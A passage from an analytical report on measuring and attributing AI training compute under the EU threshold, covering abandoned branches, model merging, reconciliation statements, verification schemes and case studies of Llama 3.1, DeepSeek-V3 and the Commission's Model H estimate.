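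Casper and colleagues would presumably count steps redone after a failure, as they do recomputation. This would be simpler, since nobody would have to prove that a failure occurred, but two developers with identical models could have different totals because one had less reliable chips. The main reason for counting unnecessary work is to stop developers from hiding useful work among it, and that is hard to do with redone steps because the developer has to produce matching failures. It makes more sense to exclude them and require the developer to show the deduction.

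### Abandoned branches

An abandoned branch is harder to classify because it can improve the released model without contributing any parameters to it. The Commission's guidelines do not mention this case either.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) relied more on timing than the final guidelines do. It proposed counting activities that formed part of the model's training or fed directly into it, but not activities before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes, small test runs and the search for good settings. A branch of the final run starts after that point, so there was a fair case for counting it under the proposal. In the final guidelines, counting instead depends on what the compute achieved. A provider can leave it out if it improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans".

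Under this test, the reason for abandoning the branch matters. Suppose the developer set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, too high, and the model got worse. The developer then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the rate. It learned from the branch that the rate was too high but gained nothing else, so it may exclude the 8.6×10^23 FLOP.

Suppose the developer trained two branches from the same checkpoint on different data mixtures, tested both and released the better one. The staff learned which mixture was better, and on a literal reading that is also a lesson, but they did not apply it in a new run. Training a second candidate gave them a better chance of releasing a good model. As with rejected synthetic samples, that favours counting the losing branch, though a provider could defend leaving it out.

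Erben and colleagues would exclude all discarded branches, which they regard as experiments that advance the field in general, like the earlier research that every new model draws on. That description fits a small test of a new idea, but not a branch that took 600,000 chip-hours and could have become the product. Casper and colleagues would count that branch.

The example run shows what is at stake.

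| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Productive training only | 9.0×10^24 |
| Productive training and redone steps | 9.36×10^24 |
| Productive training and the abandoned branch | 9.86×10^24 |
| All three | 1.02×10^25 |

Erben and colleagues' approach gives 9.0×10^24 FLOP, the figure in the top row. Casper and colleagues' approach gives at least 1.02×10^25 FLOP, before adding recomputation or evaluations. Counting either the redone steps or the branch alone would not take the run over the threshold, but counting both does.

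Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers need not track minor activities in detail if these total less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. They chose 20% because their two estimation methods disagree by about that much even after averaging. The redone steps and the branch make up 12% of the largest total above, so a developer could skip the detailed records that would show which side of the threshold the run was on. The exemption makes sense for a model at 5×10^25 FLOP, but not for one this close to the threshold.

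### A branch merged back into the model

Developers sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their parameters, a technique called *model merging*. An abandoned branch can therefore become part of the released model months after its training ended.

Suppose the branch in the example run left the main run after 7 trillion tokens and trained on another 0.96 trillion. The main run went on to 10 trillion. The developer set the branch aside, then discovered that it was better at mathematics and averaged its parameters with those of the main model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute that trained the merged weights now counts:

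- shared training, up to 7 trillion tokens: 6.3×10^24 FLOP
- the rest of the main run: 2.7×10^24 FLOP
- the branch after it split off: 8.6×10^23 FLOP
- total: 9.86×10^24 FLOP

The shared training ran only once, so adding the full history of each version would give 1.6×10^25 FLOP, of which 6.3×10^24 never took place. The guidelines contain no explicit warning against this double counting, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the separate training of each version.

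A developer may also use only part of a branch. If it merges a checkpoint from halfway along, the second half of the branch contributed nothing to the merged weights and can be treated like any other abandoned training. Only the first half's 4.3×10^23 FLOP would then be added, for a total of 9.43×10^24.

The whole branch should count, however, if the developer uses the parameters from its end, even at a low weight, for instance by combining 90% of the main model's values with 10% of the branch's. The developer had to train the whole branch to get those parameters. One could argue for counting only a tenth of the branch's compute, but the guidelines don't provide for a discount, and there is no reason to think that a branch's effect on the model is proportional to its weight in the average. Counting the whole branch is also simpler, and it prevents a developer from shrinking the total by adjusting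 a percentage. The same reasoning applies if the developer copies only some of the branch's layers.

How the developer reuses the branch can change how much compute counts. If the developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from the two versions, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the larger one (9.0×10^24 FLOP here). They admit that developers could exploit this to hide FLOP. The Commission would count both. If the developer instead uses the branch as a parent for distillation, the Commission lets it exclude the compute that trained the branch, but not the compute used to generate any private training data. A developer near the threshold might therefore prefer to distil the branch rather than merge it, even if the resulting model is just as good.

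The chips' records are little help in spotting a merge, because averaging two sets of 150 billion parameters takes only about 4.5×10^11 operations, half of what the example run used to train on a single token. The developer therefore has to track what happened to each branch, and correct the declared figure if it later uses a branch whose compute it had left out.

### Experiments before the final run

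The log of the final run doesn't include experiments, which may have used several times as much compute as the run itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
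|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that publish most of their models. Their spending figures come from their listing documents for the Hong Kong stock exchange.

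The figure for OpenAI is less certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. Those reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, R&D spending would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would be about 8%.

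The cost of the final runs is also an estimate, even for companies that publish their models. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost about $18 million to train, with a 90% confidence interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the R&D spending still includes work on them.

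These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would differ because, as Denain and Wu point out, failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs make experiments use chips less efficiently. Suppose the example run took 10% of its developer's R&D spending, and the rest of the work achieved half the utilization at the same price per chip-hour. That other work would total about 4.1×10^25 FLOP, more than four times the final run. If the run's share were MiniMax's 22.6% instead, the total would be 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

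The European count excludes most of this compute because it leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments. Developers therefore do not have to divide the compute used for shared research among several models.

But when experiments are left out, the declared figure can fall while a developer's total compute rises. Epoch AI thinks this happened with GPT-5. Its final run used less compute than the final run of GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, but the total including experiments was probably higher, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

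An experiment can also become part of the final run. Developers often rehearse with a derisking run before they commit to the full one. The developer of the example run might train the full-size model on 500 billion tokens to test the software, using 4.5×10^23 FLOP. If it then deletes the result, that compute served only as a test. If the test goes well and the developer continues from the last checkpoint, those operations are the first 5% of the final run, and all of them count toward its total.

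## Attributing logged compute to one model

A chip's counters record arithmetic, and a cluster's billing records show which customer had which chips and when, but neither records which model the work was for. A derisking run, for example, takes the same operations whether the developer later deletes the result or continues training from it, so the chips' records cannot show whether it belongs to the final model. The same is true of much other work. To attribute compute to a model, somebody has to connect chips to jobs, jobs to saved weights, and saved weights to a product, mostly with records that only the developer holds.

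### Shared clusters and model families

Suppose the 5,000 chips of the example run are in a data centre with 20,000. Over the same 65 days, the whole site would log 31.2 million chip-hours, and the run would account for a quarter of them. The rest might go to other models, experiments and answering users' questions. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, can separate this work as long as each job has its chips to itself. Erben and colleagues point out that when jobs share a chip, its utilization readings do not show how much each job used. A developer that had to count one technique and leave out another would need separate chips for each, which might slow down communication between them. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques, although the Commission's guidelines exclude several.

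Developers cannot always separate training from other work by chip. A developer might use the same 1,000 chips to answer customers' questions by day and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning by night. Both jobs run the same forward passes with the same software, but only the night's work counts as training under the European guidelines. The developer can identify that work only by recording where the generated text went.

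One base model can also lead to many releases. Suppose the developer turns the example model into a chat version, using another 3×10^23 FLOP, and a coding version, using another 1.2×10^24. If these count as separate models, each total includes the base model's compute, so the totals are 9.3×10^24 and 1.02×10^25 FLOP, and only the coding version is over the European threshold. If the whole family counts as one model, its total is 1.05×10^25, which is also the amount of compute the chips performed. Adding the two separate totals gives 1.95×10^25 because it counts the base twice, so a regulator can't check a site's log by summing the developer's declarations.

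Erben and colleagues expect the boundaries to become even vaguer if developers move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model with no clear start or end. Developers would then have to pick a cut-off date for each release and count all the compute that went into the weights up to that date.

### What the log includes and the declaration omits

Much of the work that the European rules exclude normally runs as separate jobs: training other models, evaluations, exploratory experiments, answering users' questions after release, and generating text that the developer then publishes. The scheduler's list of jobs is enough to find these if the developer has labelled them accurately. Recomputation and redone steps are harder to find because they happen inside the training job. The scheduler shows only one long job, so the developer has to divide it using the training software's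 records. An abandoned branch may be a separate job or part of the main one, depending on how the engineers started it.

### What the declaration includes and the log omits

The opposite problem arises when work that counts toward the model runs on chips outside the log. A developer can buy training text from another company's model. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers by sending prompts to a pool of outside models, having another capable model (Erben and colleagues mention GPT-4o) score the responses, and training on pairs of better and worse ones. If an outside model runs on another company's service, its forward passes don't appear in the developer's own chip log.

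Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable text of this kind. The Commission counts the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, and the same reasoning applies when somebody else owns the chips. But the buyer may not be able to calculate that compute, because it depends on the size of the seller's model. Suppose the developer of the example run buys 600 billion tokens and keeps them private. If the seller's model has 100 billion active parameters, generating the tokens took 1.2×10^23 FLOP, and the run's total stays under the threshold. If the model has a trillion, generating them took 1.2×10^24 FLOP, and the total rises to 1.02×10^25, over the threshold.

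The invoice shows how many tokens the developer bought, but not the model's size, which is often a trade secret. If the seller stated the FLOP, anyone could divide it by twice the number of tokens to get the number of active parameters. The seller could instead report the FLOP directly to the regulator, or give the buyer an upper limit.

The gap can be even larger when a developer starts from weights that someone else trained. Erben and colleagues estimate that the preference training for Tülu 405B took about 5×10^20 FLOP, while the model it started from had taken 4×10^25, about 80,000 times as much. A perfect log of that stage would contain almost none of the finished model's cumulative compute. The developer has to take the rest from a figure published by the original model's developer, or calculate it from the published model size and number of tokens.

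Finally, the developer may do part of the work at a second site, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning in another data centre. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether outside machines took part in a run. This is much weaker evidence than the second site's own log, because a transfer of the model would not stand out by size. A copy of the example model takes about 300 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, whereas its training data would take tens of terabytes.

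### The reconciliation statement

A *reconciliation statement* explains the difference between the compute that chips performed and the compute a developer declared for a model. It starts with the total compute the chips performed, subtracts work that does not count toward the model, adds work done elsewhere that does, and ends with the declared figure. Accountants use the same method when a company's accounts disagree with its bank statement, listing every payment that appears in only one of them until the balances agree.

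The version below is for the example run with full recomputation. It treats the abandoned branch as a failed experiment that the developer may leave out.

| Line | Chip-hours | FLOP | Record that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated to the run | 7.80 million | | Cloud bill, or the scheduler's assignments |
| Less idle time | 0.30 million | | Power or tensor-core readings; log of failures |
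| Less evaluations | 0.40 million | | Scheduler's job list; dated test results |
| **Executed in training** | **7.10 million** | **1.36×10^25** | Chips' performance counters |
| Less recomputation | | 3.4×10^24 | Training software's settings; a profiler check on a short stretch |
| Less abandoned branch | 0.60 million | 8.6×10^23 | History of checkpoints, including any merges |
| Less redone steps | 0.25 million | 3.6×10^23 | Step numbers that jump back; restart times; bursts of traffic to storage |
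| **Productive training** | **6.25 million** | **9.0×10^24** | Model's design and number of tokens |
| Plus purchased data, inherited weights and work at other sites | | 0 | Invoices; origin of the starting weights; other sites' logs |
| **Declared compute** | | **9.0×10^24** | |

The 1.36×10^25 FLOP is 7.1 million chip-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and the hardware FLOP utilization of 53.3%. The lines in the table are rounded; to one more digit, the calculation is 13.63 − 3.41 − 0.86 − 0.36 = 9.00, in units of 10^24 FLOP. Idle time and evaluations are subtracted before the conversion to FLOP because the 53.3% applies only to training.

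The deductions must not overlap. The 3.4×10^24 FLOP deducted for recomputation already includes recomputation during the abandoned branch and the redone steps, so the lines for those two items contain only the operations that training required. A developer that subtracted everything the chips executed during those hours would remove 4.1×10^23 FLOP twice and end up with 8.6×10^24, though each line would look reasonable by itself.

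The figure for operations executed has to come from hardware counters. If the developer calculates it from the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, the reconciliation statement will balance regardless of what the chips did.

A statement based on real counters would not balance this neatly. Padding in the matrix multiplications would add perhaps 2–3% to the count, which the developer could list and deduct. The count would also include attention, which 6ND leaves out. The chips did that work to train the model, so with texts of 8,192 tokens the developer should raise the declared figure to 9.5×10^24 FLOP instead of deducting the difference from the log. Any remaining unexplained difference should have its own line, because adding it to recomputation, the largest deduction, would hide the most useful information in the statement.

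The line with a zero is also worth keeping because it records the developer's statement that there was no purchased data. If the line were missing, the developer might have forgotten to include it.

Most of the supporting records come from the developer. The cloud bill, the seller's invoices and perhaps the storage traffic are exceptions, at least when another company runs the data centre. Researchers have proposed several ways for outsiders to verify more of the statement independently.

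### Totals from cloud providers

The simplest approach is to ask a cloud company how much compute a customer used. Heim and colleagues distinguish a *theoretical* compute budget, estimated from the hardware and an assumed utilization, from an *empirical* one, based on measurements such as operation counts, memory traffic or power. The theoretical budget needs only billing records, which track use by the second or hour for chips rented on demand and by the day or month for reserved ones.

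Either result covers everything the customer ran, so it gives only an upper bound on the compute used for any one model. Heim and colleagues make the same point about measured operations, some of which may not have contributed to a particular job.

An upper bound can still rule customers out. On chips like those in the example run, 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit training takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours at peak speed, so a customer that rented fewer could not have done that much 16-bit training with this provider. With 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the minimum would be 1.4 million chip-hours. For the example run, the method gives the same upper bound as the log, 2.8×10^25 FLOP, or more if the customer also rented chips for other work. The provider can get a lower figure by assuming a utilization below 100%, but if the assumed utilization is too low, the figure is no longer an upper bound.

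Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the idea into an auditing procedure. The cloud provider would calculate FLOP for each job, add up each customer's jobs, check the total against billed chip-hours, and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor twice a year. They designed the procedure for a possible limit on how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers, though American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. A customer's total is the right quantity for such a limit, but attributing compute to a model would require keeping the figures for each job and getting the developer to explain which jobs went into which model.

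Providers can learn something about a job without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on machine-level data have distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers tested these classifiers mostly on jobs they ran themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A classifier that recognizes training also can't identify which released model the training produced.

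The approach assumes that the regulator can combine records from every provider a developer uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues think that splitting a run to stay under a threshold would be difficult anyway, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so the developer would need more than ten providers. Their argument assumes a threshold just above existing models and a run ten times larger. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the run is 1.05×10^25, the developer can keep the total at each provider under the threshold by moving a tenth of the work to a second provider.

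It also assumes that the provider is independent of the developer, which is not true of a company like Google that trains models in its own data centres. But the developer reveals little, because the provider already knows what it rented out, and the regulator learns the scale and timing of the developer's activity but nothing about the model's design or data.

### Accounting for a whole site

Another approach starts with the total computation a data centre could have performed and requires the operator to account for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach for a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

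Attributing logged compute to one model requires a reliable total for the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server, along with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Converting the hours to FLOP is harder, because if a developer's chips achieve higher utilization than the inspectors assumed, some of its compute goes uncounted. Mixed hardware can also leave compute uncounted. Suppose server 1 can do 100 operations on job A or 200 on job B, while server 2 can do 200 on job A or 100 on job B. An operator could claim that it ran job A on server 1 and job B on server 2, for a total of 200 operations, when it actually swapped the jobs and did 400.

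In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5×10^25 because they did a lot of recomputing. If inspectors compare only the totals, 5×10^24 operations have no declared purpose, and they can't tell whether these were recomputation or a second, forbidden job. A reconciliation statement would narrow the question, because full recomputation adds only a third, or 3.3×10^24. The operator would have to explain the other 1.7×10^24 separately, perhaps by showing that the software repeated some operations more than once.

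An operator has to account for more of its site's chip time to show that a declared run stayed just below the threshold than to rule out a large undeclared run. At 40% utilization, 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 22% of the invented site's 31.2 million. An operator that can account for 80% of its chip time has therefore ruled out a separate hidden run of that size at that utilization. But to show that the example run itself stayed below the threshold, it has to rule out another 10^24 FLOP of training for the same model. That takes only 0.69 million chip-hours, or 2.2% of the site's total, so the operator would have to account for about 98% of its chip time.

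Confirming a declared training run by rerunning parts of it is also the most intrusive of these approaches. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors rerun short segments, as in Shavit's scheme. The inspectors would need the model's code, saved weights, data, settings and even the random numbers that the software used. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which may require new hardware or very strict security. The operator would also have to explain the site's other work, some of which may belong to customers with their own secrets.

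Inspectors can exclude some chip time from the training total without access to code. They could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between groups. This makes training across many groups impractical, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data at every step, but each group can still run a finished model, which sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods available soon. It fits the European definition of training compute less well, because that definition includes compute used to generate private synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, and a group of chips with a slow connection could do this for months.

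### Receipts for each intermediate result

In the remaining approach, the chips themselves would track where each operation went. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a guarantee processor, the separate monitoring processor in one of the metering designs described earlier. Whenever the AI chip passes on an intermediate result, such as an update to part of the model, the guarantee processor would attach a verifiable *receipt* for the computation behind it. Each receipt would build on earlier ones, back to the random numbers with which training began, so the finished weights would come with a total for the computation that produced them.

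The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sets out how the counting would work:

1. The operator switches the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The monitoring hardware gives the new session an identification number and sets its FLOP counter to zero.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the hardware attaches its whole log, with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data.
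3. The receiving hardware adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If it already has a count for a chip, it keeps the higher one.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents the hardware from counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The full log is small, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

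Receipts would solve much of the problem of shared clusters, since a job that never sends data to the model's chips never enters the model's log. They would also cover a second site with the same hardware. But they count every operation that *could* have affected the result, a very broad definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines training compute in much the same way, including data preparation. Under that rule, the receipts of a private parent model also count toward a model distilled from it. The student in the earlier example would total at least 5.8×10^25 FLOP, whereas the European guidelines give 1.3×10^25.

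The hardware would also count recomputation, because the chips performed it. Whether it would count redone steps and the abandoned branch depends on the restart procedure. If the operator restarts every chip before going back to a checkpoint, the new sessions begin at zero, and the checkpoint carries only the counts from before it was saved. If the chips keep running, their counters still include the lost work. The example run's receipt could therefore show anything from 1.2×10^25 to 1.36×10^25 FLOP, plus any evaluations the same chips ran. The receipt would be excellent evidence of the operations executed, but the developer would still need the rest of the reconciliation statement.

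Two gaps remain. The first is that a chip might generate thousands of attempts at a problem, reject them all and send nothing on, so its work would never appear in the model's log. *Technical Options* acknowledges this possible exception, which matters in Europe because rejected samples count toward training compute there. The second is data from outside the system, which could be the product of an earlier training run. The report suggests recording a digital fingerprint of all such data and either having an auditor confirm that people wrote it or making the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 by continuing from one run to the next. Text bought from another company's model would also be outside data, unless the seller's chips issued receipts too.

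All this requires hardware that does not yet exist and that governments, developers and chip makers would have to trust. *Technical Options* estimates that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, before any large-scale installation.

Petrie and colleagues explain that the hardware could combine its receipts into a single statement that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or anything about the design. This would work well for a model far below the threshold, but not for the example run, whose chips executed more than 10^25 operations even though its declared compute is lower. To justify the deductions, the developer would have to disclose its software settings, its failures and what became of the abandoned branch.

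## Testing the comparison on published disclosures

A few developers have published a model's size, amount of training data and chip-hours, so anyone can estimate its training FLOP either from the size and data or from the chip-hours. The published hours are totals without an itemized log, so a full reconciliation statement isn't possible, but we can still measure how much the two estimates differ for real models. For one model, they fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

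### The 23-model comparison

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one set of estimates on the other had an R² of 0.897.

R² measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit, but not whether the two estimates are equal. If the hardware method gave exactly twice the architecture-based figure for every model, R² would still be 1. R² also tends to be high when the models differ enormously in size, because a model that took thousands of times as much compute as another will look far larger by either method. An R² of 0.897 is therefore good evidence that both methods can tell a large run from a small one, but little evidence of how accurately they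 would measure a run 10% below a threshold.

The average of 1.4 is more useful, although it hides some large gaps. Erben and colleagues' worked formula divides the higher estimate by the lower, so no ratio can be less than 1. If no ratio were above 2 either, the standard deviation could not exceed about 0.5. The published standard deviation is 0.68, so if all the ratios were calculated this way, at least one of the 23 models must have exceeded the factor of two that Erben and colleagues, citing earlier research, give as the maximum difference. For example, 21 models at 1.19 and two at 3.6 would produce almost exactly the published average and standard deviation.

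The sample is also biased towards agreement, because it contains only developers who chose to disclose. When a developer supplied the MFU for the hardware-based estimate, the two estimates were not independent.

### Llama 3.1

Meta has published nearly everything the comparison needs for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a pre-training budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives 3.79×10^25, so the published total is evidently an architecture-based estimate. Meta separately reports 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours could have yielded 1.10×10^26 FLOP. Dividing the architecture-based estimate by this maximum gives the *implied utilization*, the fraction of peak speed at which the two disclosures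 would agree:

3.79×10^25 ÷ 1.10×10^26 = 35%.

That is normal for a large run but lower than any MFU Meta reported. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips with texts of 131,072 tokens. At 41% MFU, the chip-hours give 4.5×10^25 FLOP, 19% more than the published total.

Attention explains about a third of this gap. The detailed count that includes it is 4.06×10^25 FLOP, which raises the implied utilization to 37%. At an MFU of 41%, that much work would take 27.8 million chip-hours, leaving 3 million, or a tenth of the total, unexplained. Interruptions could account for much of the remainder, since the cluster spent a little over 90% of one 54-day period on effective training. Fine-tuning explains very little of it; Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

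Recomputation is not part of the explanation for most of the run, because Meta's engineers saved enough memory to train on texts of about 8,000 tokens without it. A regulator reading the chips' counters would therefore have had no large deduction to check in that phase. Model summaries rarely include such details, but this one removes what would otherwise be the largest line in the reconciliation statement.

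The smaller models in the family fit less well. Meta reports 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model. It trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies utilizations of 25% and 14%. Small models do less arithmetic for each exchange of data between chips, so some decline in utilization is plausible, although the hours may also include work other than the main run.

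By 6ND, training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold for systemic risk. A regulator with chip-hours but no utilization figure might reasonably assume the 41% that Meta achieved on the larger model, using the same type of chip in the same year. That would give an estimate of 1.02×10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the 2.788 million chip-hours into 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for adapting the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. As calculated earlier, 6ND gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, which implies 35% utilization, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B.

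A follow-up paper from DeepSeek, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), allows a closer comparison. It puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion by the shortcut. The paper's figure gives a total of 3.7×10^24 FLOP over 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies a utilization of 39.0%. DeepSeek reports an MFU of 38.9%.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the follow-up paper, 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, a trillion tokens take about 180,000 chip-hours, which is the figure in the technical report. Multiplying 180,000 by the 14.8 trillion tokens used in training gives 2,664,000 chip-hours, exactly the published total for pre-training. DeepSeek therefore seems to have calculated the hours from the training speed instead of reading them from a log. It would have used the same speed to calculate the MFU. Multiplying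 the hours by the MFU cancels out the speed and leaves the number of tokens times the FLOP per token, so the result would match the architecture-based estimate even if the cluster had been idle for a month in the middle of training.

DeepSeek also reports that it never had to roll training back to an earlier checkpoint, so the real hours may have been close to the calculated ones. This could be confirmed from a billing record but not from the published figures.

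Other developers have calculated their hours in the same way. For the original LLaMA 65B, Meta's researchers used a speed of 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100s to calculate that training on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 21 days. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* used the same speed to calculate an MFU of 49.5%. The 21-day figure implies an MFU of 47%, and attention probably accounts for most of the difference.

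*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, openly describes deriving its total of about 15,600 chip-hours from a measured speed, which averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100 across its runs. The paper also gives utilization as 56% of the manufacturer's peak and as 70% of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, a published estimate of the most an H100 can achieve in practice. Multiplying the 70% by the manufacturer's peak would overstate the speed, and any FLOP total calculated from it, by about a quarter.

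Llama 3.1 405B is a better test than these runs because its figures don't match perfectly. Hours taken from real records would include restarts and waiting, so one would expect a gap of 10% or 20%.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also shows how much the choice of attention formula affects the FLOP count of a real run. The MFU of 38.9% excludes the unneeded half of the comparisons between tokens. Including that half raises the MFU to 43.7% and the total from 3.7×10^24 to about 4.2×10^24 FLOP.

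An outside estimate supports the general scale of DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied its own formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and predicted 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. Together, these predictions imply about 320 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or a third of the 16-bit peak. By this estimate, DeepSeek's reported hours are reasonable for a well-run cluster, but the paper did not test whether DeepSeek had used them.

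The chip-hours alone come close to showing that the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, but ruling out a breach also requires some evidence of utilization. At full 16-bit speed, all 2.788 million chip-hours would yield 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, in which the chips are twice as fast, so the upper bound is about 2×10^25. At the reported utilization of 38.9%, the total for all three stages is 3.9×10^24 FLOP.

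### What DeepSeek's quoted cost left out

DeepSeek priced the 2.788 million hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. People widely quoted this total as the cost of creating the model, but the technical report states that it covers only the official training. It excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes the training of the parent model, DeepSeek-R1, an omission that Casper and colleagues criticize.

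This was a dispute about what the total should include. Both sides could accept the 2.788 million hours and agree that the other work took place. People had repeated the headline number without its list of exclusions.

The price per chip-hour is a separate source of uncertainty. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so its $2 figure was an assumed rental price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used a lower price, about $1.16 per chip-hour, and predicted a cost of $2.9 million. At that price, DeepSeek's hours would cost $3.2 million. A rule based on cost, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, would have to specify the price as well as the work covered.

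The omissions make little difference for the European compute threshold. The official training would need another 6.1×10^24 FLOP to reach 10^25. DeepSeek's experiments could have used that much, but the European count excludes exploratory research and R1's training. It includes the compute used to generate private text for V3 with R1, but if R1 had the same number of active parameters as V3, it would have had to generate about 83 trillion tokens to reach the threshold this way, more than five times V3's pre-training data. The total could be much higher under Casper and colleagues' broad count, but DeepSeek's published hours are not enough to calculate how much higher.

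### Model H

The largest discrepancy comes from the European Commission's own guidelines, which estimate the training compute of eight unnamed models, labeled A to H, to support the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The highest estimate is for Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters. As mentioned earlier, the Commission assumed 50% utilization to convert this model's 370,000 H100-hours into 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

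The description matches Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card lists the same 370,000 hours on the same version of the H100. It also gives two numbers that the Commission did not use: 1.23 billion parameters and "up to 9T tokens" of training data. The shortcut then gives

6 × (1.23×10^9) × (9×10^12) = 6.6×10^22 FLOP.

That is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calculated 5.4×10^22 after rounding the parameter count down to 1 billion. Its table covers ten open models from other developers, and Llama 3.2 1B is the only one below 10^23.

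The hours and the shortcut agree only if the chips ran at 5% of their peak. The model card contains enough information to test most of the possible explanations for such a low figure.

The operations that 6ND omits can't explain the gap. Full recomputation would add only a third, bringing the total to 8.9×10^22 FLOP. To close the gap, attention would have to take nine times as much compute as all the operations that involve parameters. In a model with a width of about 2,000, which is typical for this size, that would require texts averaging more than 200,000 tokens, but this model can handle at most 128,000. Extra training data can't explain the gap either. At 50% utilization, the chips would have processed 89 trillion tokens, ten times the stated maximum.

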